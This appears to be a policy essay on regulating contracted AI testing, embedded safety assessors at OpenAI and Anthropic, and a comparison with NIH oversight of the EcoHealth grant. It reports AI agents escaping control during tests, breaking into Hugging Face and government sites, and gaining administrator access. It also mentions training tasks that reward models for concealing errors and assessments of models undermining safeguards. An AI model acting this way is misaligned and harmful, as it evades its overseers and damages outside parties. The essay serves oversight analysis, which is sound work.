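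From 2028, a large developer will have to hire an auditor, who must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job. These clearly include the developer's contract with the tester and any transcripts the developer has received, but it is much less clear that they include records only the tester has, such as its network settings. The law penalises a developer that fails to have the audit done, but not a contractor that refuses to cooperate.

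The auditor does have a reason to ask about contractors, because its report has to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and authority to make sure that the developer, its employees "and its contractors" implement them. This is the only mention of contractors in the operative part of the law. A developer that couldn't produce any evidence about its tester would risk a bad report. It could avoid this by including a right of audit and a flow-down clause for subcontractors in the tester's contract.

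The audit is also limited to the duties in Section 10, which concern the framework and transparency, and does not cover the duty in Section 15 to report incidents. An auditor might therefore check whether the developer has a procedure for recognising incidents without having to decide whether the developer reported its most recent one. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and even regulators' access to the report is subject to redactions.

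The law doesn't fully guarantee the auditor's independence either. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't expressly prevent a company that tests a developer's models from also auditing that developer. If a court didn't consider the testing contract a financial interest, the tester could assess the controls on its own work. The audit report would have to disclose the conflict, which helps, but less than a ban would.

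None of the three laws requires anyone to keep the transcript and settings of each test. They require a developer to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and Illinois adds the audit report. A developer could meet these requirements and still be unable to reconstruct what happened at the contractor.

### Whether the tester's staff can speak up

An engineer at the contractor might notice the break-in and want to warn California while her employer stays silent. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes her job quite well, and the definition doesn't specify who must employ her. The law also forbids a developer to sign any contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing serious dangers to the authorities, which could include a confidentiality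 agreement between the developer and the contractor.

That reading is possible but optimistic. The rest of the chapter covers the developer's own workplace, including posted notices and an internal channel for anonymous reports. The ban on retaliation applies only to the developer, so it wouldn't stop the contractor from firing her. A freelancer who writes training tasks has an even weaker claim, because she may not be anyone's employee. Illinois uses nearly the same wording and has the same problem.

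SB 53 leaves in force California's general whistleblower law, which may help a contractor's employee in California but is unlikely to help one in another country. An employee abroad would have to rely for practical protection on the contract between the two companies or the law of the country where she works.

### The EU's wider net

The EU's AI Act also focuses on one company, the *provider* of a model, but its threshold is lower. The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses this risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations (Article 51). The invented model used eleven times that amount. A Code of Practice gives more detail on how companies that sign it should meet these duties.

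It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model before its release. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service (Article 2(8)). But putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use" (Article 3(11)), and Recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that companies use only internally and concludes that the Act would cover most of those doing real work in the EU.

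The contractor's test looks more like the testing that Article 2(8) excludes. But if the developer later released the model in the EU, the Code would apply to the earlier test, because Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before release. A developer that had ignored its tester's findings would then struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

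The EU rules are also more likely to require a report of the break-in. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and Kwon and Casper give serious cybersecurity breaches as an example. This duty doesn't depend on a death or a billion dollars of damage. Kwon and Casper don't discuss incidents at contractors, so it is uncertain how quickly the developer would have to get the facts from a contractor.

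EU law also gives contract workers better protection when they report violations. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act (Article 87), and that directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A tester in Dublin would have clearer protection than one in San Francisco, though an engineer outside the EU could still find the directive hard to use.

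### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. They were concerned about models that a developer uses to write code, run experiments or automate research but does not sell. Such models often have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems than public ones. They identified three gaps, and each applies to the invented test to a different degree.

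*Unclear scope.* California and New York require developers to review risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The developer could therefore decide that its own work with the model was still research rather than extensive use. The contractor's test falls outside the legal definition of deployment. It also falls outside Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment, which covers only use within the organisation that developed the system, because the test takes place at another company.

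Compliance checks can fall behind changes to a model. A developer might assess a model in January, then retrain it and give it new tools throughout February. Each change could be too small to trigger a new disclosure under the developer's own criteria, even if the combined effect was large. Outside testing makes this slightly worse because the contractor may be testing a different version from the one the developer assessed. The EU's Code requires an update after a material change in capability, but the developer still judges what is material.

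Regulators can't readily find out which unreleased models exist or what they can do, and they can demand documents only if they know whom to ask and what for. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no outside signals, such as user complaints, and that information comes only from the developer. This part of their argument applies least well to the invented project, where the two cloud companies know about the clusters and the contractor has used the model. But the state laws don't require anyone to collect the information these companies hold.

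Kwon and Casper make two claims about the EU rules that seem to conflict. They say a company owes detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market, so regulators won't see these reports for internal models. But they also argue that a model in internal use often counts as being on the market. If that is right, the developer may owe the detailed report for such a model, though this will remain uncertain until a regulator or court decides.

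They discuss several remedies without endorsing any. The most useful one for contracted work would base duties on what a model does or how it is set up, including whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Such a rule would apply to the invented test wherever it took place and whatever the companies called it, but it would rely on the developer to report its own settings. A limit on the compute used to run a model would be easier to verify, but could miss a short, dangerous test and catch a long, harmless one.

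Continuous logs would help more directly, because an outsider could later check which version the contractor had tested. Kwon and Casper also suggest regular inspections, reports with the underlying test data, and fines that rise with revenue. All of these would cost more than a quarterly summary, and regulators would need staff who could understand the records. The Illinois audit is a small step in that direction, but it happens only once a year.

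The federal bill in the study, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could cover the contractor's test, which the state laws exclude. It defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access "outside the custody of the developer". The bill would also let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model parameters. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper wrote.

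If the department knew about the test, it could then object before testing began. But a developer might respond by testing more of its models in-house, where the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment wouldn't apply. A better rule would require notice of a dangerous outside test without treating it as a release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California has gone to court as well as relying on its new reporting rules. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the company's alleged cyberattacks.

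The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, along with 100 unidentified parties whom the state may name later. Its two claims are unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

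The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

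The complaint also alleges that OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, an internal alert led staff to stop the test the day before the two companies connected their findings. The earlier missed alerts matter more to the state's case than this discrepancy.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more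 than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

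Pusateri's complaint about being singled out has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also broken into outside systems. But those developers may also face similar suits. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The state is seeking changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a much higher total, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

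The case won't directly settle who is responsible for a contractor's work, because OpenAI ran the test itself, but the legal theories could still apply to contracted work. Nuisance law has no compute threshold and isn't limited to frontier developers, so a state could try to use it against a testing firm that left a network open. A developer that had hired the firm would probably say it had relied on a specialist. California might reply, as it argues now, that the decision to test a dangerous model in an unsafe environment was the developer's.

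### The developer alone or the contractor too

There are good reasons to hold the developer answerable for everything. It decided to train the model, remove the safeguards and hire the contractor, and it usually has the most money to pay for harm. A regulator could deal with one company and wouldn't need to work out the supply chain first. The developer could use its contracts to demand whatever it needed from its suppliers.

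Some of that pressure may come without any new duties. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, written about the version before the 2026 amendment, predicted that the law would still affect companies it doesn't cover when their business partners checked on them.

Direct duties might also lead a university group or small testing firm to stop testing dangerous models if it needed a compliance department to continue. Developers would then depend even more on the few large testers that could afford one. SB 53 aims to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it would be odd to exempt a small developer while putting heavy duties on a five-person team that tests a larger developer's model.

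But current laws don't make the developer answer for everything. The reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never questions its contractor has less to report. New York's law also expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another party was responsible for the harm (§1427(3)). That is fair if the contractor was at fault, and it doesn't excuse the developer from reporting, but the contractor it blames has no duties under the same law.

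When several developers share a tester, contracts can't fully ensure that everyone affected by an incident is warned. Each developer can require the tester to report incidents involving its own model, but none has much reason to pay for warnings to its competitors, and some may insist on confidentiality clauses that prevent such warnings. A legal duty to warn every affected developer would override those clauses and apply equally to all the tester's customers.

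It is probably better to keep the developer answerable in every case and give contractors a few narrow duties. A contractor that runs models with reduced safeguards should have to tell all affected developers about a serious fault within a fixed time, keep the transcripts and settings, and let its staff report dangers to the authorities. Data labellers and ordinary cloud providers wouldn't need these duties. A US state may struggle to fine a tester abroad, so the law could let developers hire foreign testers only if the testers accept the same duties by contract.

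A smaller change that would also help is to treat the developer as knowing whatever its contractor knows about an incident in work done on its behalf. In the invented case, California's 15 days would then end on 16 March, six days before the contractor told the developer anything. Developers would soon insist that contractors notify them promptly. Legislators would also have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because the earlier deadline would have no effect on break-ins that nobody has to report.

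## Outside assessors working inside developers

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, but outside groups are already working inside the largest developers by invitation. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give such assessors the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. METR's observations at Anthropic that autumn and OpenAI's later agreements with four organisations give a first idea of what these promises mean.

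### What each assessor may see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later assessors may therefore get different terms.

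OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each organisation a different task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
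- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

The terms are clearest for three of the five arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may see | Data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models | Selected models, code, training data, rewards and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
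| For how long | 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Who chooses the staff it interviews | Unclear; METR held about 15 interviews | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest people | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Who can redact or block publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and restrict the use of staff conversations | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
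| Who pays | No fee; Anthropic provides free use of its models | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers compute, equipment and workspace |

The details about METR's staffing and payment come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The details about Apollo's come from its own announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, but the point about interviews comes from Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

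METR's terms at OpenAI are less clear. It can set its own priorities within the one training run, question saved copies of the model and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI admits in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't agreed on its scope. It isn't clear how long METR will have or whom it may interview. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

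Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. A company that helps debug a training run is doing part of the developer's work, so it is a contractor in the ordinary sense, even if it also publishes some of what it learns. Someone else would have to judge whether the debugging was done well.

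### Whether this is an employee's access

Transluce states that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also has to finish in six weeks, a limit an employee wouldn't normally face.

The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on documents. In an NPR report, carried by MPR News as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to each other. Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

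The missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack are a good test of these rules. An assessor who interviewed only the leaders in charge of incident response would have learned nothing useful about the agents' message board, because those leaders had missed its significance. With access to the responders' messages, the assessor might have found the board in an afternoon. A responder who wanted to raise the matter privately with an assessor would have had to accept that her employer would hear about the meeting.

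Apollo also can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement, a step called *attestation*, or Apollo establishes the fact independently. This is sensible because employees can be wrong about things outside their own team. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would then know only that information is missing.

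Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. All three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. OpenAI had apparently fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, employees who remember them may be careful about what they tell an assessor.

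In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. This doesn't answer the complaint about Altman's promise, but the access is still valuable because Transluce will read a model's unedited reasoning and METR will study a training run from the inside. By comparison, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose summaries were sometimes wrong.

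### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first large result of this kind of access. It examines whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If so, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards for them.

METR's main evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. For Anthropic's models, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

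METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed about 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

The doubling is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's staff didn't fully agree with each other.

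Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. The figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. METR made the same point in May, when it criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. Even if the employees are right, a person who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

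Inside access changed the estimate. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it hadn't released, and METR saw their scores. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

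METR had less to work with in earlier reviews. In October 2025, Anthropic shared unredacted documents, written answers and interviews for METR's review of a pilot report on sabotage risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different risk, examining Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". The correction was useful, but METR was assessing Anthropic's argument rather than making its own, which it could do by November.

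### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report. It left the main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was better than in spring, when METR updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report and noted that the company's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, without assessing whether omitting it was appropriate.

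Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that the details were commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and make the risk worse.

This is a good reason not to publish the evidence. If METR had found a training method that doubled the pace of research, people worried about that pace shouldn't want every developer to have it. But this only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, and isn't a reason to stop a second assessor, or a government official bound to confidentiality, from reading the full version and checking METR's reasoning.

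The redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips or of good research ideas. METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is perhaps the most important statement in the report for anyone forecasting the next year, but readers cannot check it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

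*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows what readers can lose when a developer controls the wording. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It wrote that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public sentence made an uncertain estimate sound like a limit Anthropic was safely below, although it wasn't false.

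The most worrying conclusion was left unredacted, so the redactions don't look like an attempt to hide bad news. This is only modest evidence of good faith, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

METR had no power to act on what it found, such as by slowing down a training run. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic promised its own report on where it stands against that policy, and METR can disagree in public if the company reads the evidence differently.

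### What assessors can see of contractors' work

None of the known terms gives an assessor a right to visit a contractor, inspect a data supplier's records or ask a cloud company for its logs. Transluce's published terms don't mention contractors. They cover OpenAI's models, tests, transcripts and documents, and Transluce's staff will work on site at OpenAI. Apollo's and METR's arrangements also appear to concern material the developer already holds.

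That material includes some of what contractors produce. Apollo can examine relevant training data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the model's reasoning and rewards where these are available. If OpenAI bought a task that rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo could find it there and tell OpenAI to remove it. But finding other tasks by the same author would depend on whether OpenAI had recorded where each one came from. To learn why the author wrote the task that way, someone would have to talk to a supplier, or to a freelancer two contracts away from OpenAI.

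Tests run outside the developer are harder for assessors to examine. Transluce may read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, but only those that OpenAI has. OpenAI relied on Irregular's own investigation of the break-in that occurred during Irregular's test. An assessor at OpenAI's offices would also have had to rely on Irregular if it held the records, and could not have checked the network settings without its help.

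METR's work at Anthropic is the best example for rented clusters. METR used Anthropic's internal data and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Relying on that data was reasonable, since Anthropic knows what it ran. The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic have billing records that could have confirmed the totals, but METR doesn't appear to have seen any. Nothing suggests that the figures were wrong, but a government that relied on a similar assessment to enforce a limit on training would want the billing records too.

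An assessor would need a contractor's consent to extend its access there, and developers don't usually own their contractors' records. Developers could write a right of access into new contracts. A contractor like Irregular, which works for several competitors, would reasonably insist that OpenAI's assessor see only OpenAI's tests. That limited access would still be enough to check whether a particular test network was closed.

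### Who is responsible for the whole

OpenAI describes using several assessors as a way to get diverse expertise. This helps because few organisations are equally good at reading a model's internals and designing tests for deception. But four assessors who study different things don't check each other's work.

Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor has a 50% chance of noticing a serious fault in whatever it examines. If four assessors independently examine the same thing, the chance that all of them miss the fault is

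$$0.5^4 = 6.25\%.$$

If each assessor examines a different part of the company, only one of them can find the fault, so the chance of missing it stays at 50%. The chance of missing it is 100% if nobody examines the part with the fault.

OpenAI's scheme is somewhere in between. Apollo and METR will both look at how models behave during training, so one may catch what the other misses. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's failure to act on the June alert was largely a problem of that kind.

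Some problems also show up only when someone combines the findings. Apollo might discover that a training task had rewarded a model for concealing errors, while Transluce discovers that OpenAI rarely tests for concealment. Either could seem like a moderate weakness in a long report. Together they would mean that OpenAI had taught a model to hide errors and then failed to check whether it did. Transluce's published terms don't specify whether it may exchange findings with the other three.

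The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is the body most likely to see the assessors' findings together. Transluce will give it a complete, unredacted report and can bring it disputes over access or redactions. It isn't clear whether the committee will receive full reports from all four assessors. If it does, it will know more than any of them and should then be accountable for assessing the findings as a whole. The committee is part of the organisation being assessed, although Transluce calls it an independent oversight committee, and the assessors' terms don't require it to publish its conclusions.

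The publication rules could keep the most important findings from the public, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found in December that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar danger in a similar model, the committee would learn about it, but Hugging Face would not.

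At Anthropic, METR both studied the pace of research and agreed to investigate the company's test incidents, so it could connect what it learned from each. But if METR misreads the evidence, or becomes too comfortable with a company whose cooperation it needs, no other assessor has seen enough to object. Mother Jones complained that OpenAI set very different terms for each of its assessors. Different terms are hard to avoid when the tasks differ, but outsiders need to know which findings came from deep access and which from a few weeks with selected documents.

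### Assurance levels and internal audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first is close to the outside testing that developers already commission, with limited time and access. The paper recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously and could detect a developer trying to deceive them, which would make the results strong enough to support an international treaty.

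The higher levels would be hard to reach without examining contracted work. At the first level, an auditor could accept the developer's word that a test contractor had closed its network. An auditor who has to allow for deception couldn't rely on the developer's word, because a developer could hide work by moving it to a site the auditor never visits. The auditor would need a full list of contractors and sites, and some records directly from them, such as the cloud companies' bills. By this standard, a six-week assessment of selected models and tests belongs near the bottom of the scale, however good the assessors are.

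Another proposal, from December 2025, would have frontier developers set up an *internal audit function*, a team that checks whether the rest of the company follows its own controls. The team would report to the board, so that the managers it checks can't set aside its findings without the board knowing. Banks have long had such teams. The proposal sets out options for what the team audits, how often, how much secret information it sees, and whether its staff are employees, outsiders or both.

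An internal team is well placed to follow work to contractors because it can see every contract and doesn't have to leave after four months. It could keep a list of suppliers and sites, which no outside assessor appears to have, check that each contract includes audit rights and flow-down clauses, and visit the riskiest contractors. Before a test with reduced safeguards, it could ask the tester for proof that the network is closed. It could also show the board which parts of the chain no outside assessor has examined.

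The developer pays its internal audit team and decides what the team may publish, so the team can't replace outside assessors. The simplest way to combine the two is to give the outside assessors the team's list of contractors and let them choose which to examine. If the developer hires an outside firm to do its internal audits, as the proposal allows, that firm needs to be on the list too.

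## How pathogen research and defence contracting track subcontracted work

Assessors inside a developer see what the developer agrees to show them. A government that pays for sensitive work has more power, because its terms can bind the contractor and every subcontractor. The United States has set such terms for virus research abroad and for the companies that supply its armed forces. The terms were fairly strict in both cases, but officials later found that many organisations weren't following them.

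### A grant that went through EcoHealth to Wuhan

In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk of coronaviruses passing from bats to people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through a *subaward*, the grant equivalent of a subcontract.

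The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) later audited this grant and two newer ones. Its report, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), covers about $8.0 million, of which $1.8 million went to eight subrecipients. The auditors examined who was supposed to monitor the research and whether they did, but didn't assess the science.

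NIH had no direct relationship with the institute. Federal rules made EcoHealth responsible for monitoring it:

| Level | Main duties | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Review EcoHealth's progress every year; follow up on a late report within 30 days | It took almost two years to ask for a missing report |
| EcoHealth | Assess the institute's risks, monitor its work, list subawards publicly and tell NIH about certain results | It monitored the institute regularly, but listed no subawards until July 2020 |
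| Wuhan institute | Do the research; give EcoHealth, NIH and the inspector general access to relevant records | It cooperated for several years, but didn't supply the laboratory records NIH requested in 2021 |

EcoHealth's staff met the institute's staff in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and from 2017 EcoHealth also completed risk assessments and monitoring checklists. But this supervision did not give NIH a copy of the laboratory records, which it needed when a dispute later arose about one experiment.

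### The late report and the missing notebooks

In 2016, NIH staff asked whether the research fell under a US funding pause on experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. They decided it didn't, but required EcoHealth to stop work and inform NIH if a modified virus grew much better than expected. In the fifth year of the grant, EcoHealth had to notify NIH "immediately" if a modified virus showed more than ten times (one log) the growth of the natural strain.

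EcoHealth's report for that year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started the report in NIH's online system in July 2019 but didn't submit it until 3 August 2021, after NIH had asked for it in a letter from Lauer (2021). In the same letter, NIH asked for subaward agreements and subrecipients' audit reports.

EcoHealth says that the system locked it out because NIH had renewed the grant, and that NIH didn't answer its questions or return its calls. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth contacted NIH in July 2019 about the report, but found no evidence that EcoHealth mentioned a technical problem.

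When NIH read the report, it concluded that one of the institute's experiments had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have notified NIH immediately. EcoHealth replied that this was a follow-up analysis of an experiment it had already described in its 2018 report. NIH couldn't tell from the two reports whether they described the same experiment.

Either version reflects badly on the monitoring. If EcoHealth is right, NIH had the result in 2018 and apparently didn't react to it; if NIH is right, it learned of the result about two years late. HHS OIG agreed with NIH that a progress report doesn't count as immediate notification, but also found that NIH had never clearly defined how or when EcoHealth should give that notification.

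The original notebooks might have settled the question. On 5 November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth to get them, along with the electronic files behind both reports. EcoHealth had the right to examine these records under its agreement with the institute, but the institute didn't respond to its request. The auditors noted that political problems in the country where the research takes place can limit what a recipient can get.

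EcoHealth objected that NIH had told it to stop paying the institute 18 months before asking for the records. The objection is fair, because by then EcoHealth had little leverage over the institute. But it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have collected copies during the years when the institute was cooperating.

### An empty register and a botched termination

US law requires most recipients of federal grants to report subawards of $25,000 or more in a central system. EcoHealth reported none of its subawards there before July 2020. Its financial statements for the four years to June 2019 also left out the proper amounts, on its accountants' advice. The auditors thought NIH should have noticed as early as 2016, when it was renewing the grant for a third year.

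NIH already knew about the Wuhan institute from an EcoHealth grant application, but anyone outside NIH who relied on the empty register to see where the money went would have missed the institute. NIH could have found the omission by comparing the register with its own files.

Stopping the money was much easier. On 19 April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop funding the institute, and EcoHealth agreed on 21 April. On 24 April NIH terminated the whole grant "for convenience", which wasn't a valid reason under the regulations, and the notice didn't explain how to appeal. NIH withdrew the termination in July and suspended the grant instead. It then corresponded with EcoHealth about the suspension for more than two years before ending the institute's subaward in August 2022.

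### What followed the audit

HHS OIG made nine recommendations to NIH and six to EcoHealth, and told EcoHealth to refund $89,171 in costs the grants didn't allow, such as bonuses and tuition. It recommended that NIH:

- monitor recipients with foreign subrecipients more closely
- define "immediate notification"
- consider referring the Wuhan institute for *debarment*, a ban on receiving federal funds.

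The auditors told EcoHealth to make sure it could get all records of research at subrecipients' sites. This was a reasonable demand, but EcoHealth's contract already gave it that right, and the auditors didn't explain how EcoHealth could enforce it against an institute in China.

NIH agreed or generally agreed with the recommendations. It had already attached new conditions to EcoHealth's funding in August 2022, including inspections of subrecipients' facilities every six months and two progress reports a year. EcoHealth said it had repaid the money, although it disputed some of the costs. The health department debarred the Wuhan institute in 2023 and EcoHealth in January 2025. In May 2025 NIH announced that it would replace foreign subawards with separate awards linked to the main grant, giving it a direct relationship with the foreign partner.

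NIH had promised to define "immediate notification" within 90 days of the audit's publication. In July 2026, defining the term was the only recommendation still open, according to HHS OIG's tracking page for the audit, *National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*. It is one of the easiest to carry out, and it concerns the requirement meant to ensure that NIH was warned about a dangerous result.

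NIH also had trouble with foreign organisations it funded directly, and did not receive about three-quarters of the audit reports they were required to submit, according to HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*. Direct awards will therefore help only if NIH gets better at collecting and reading the reports recipients must submit.

### Certifying defence suppliers before they get the work

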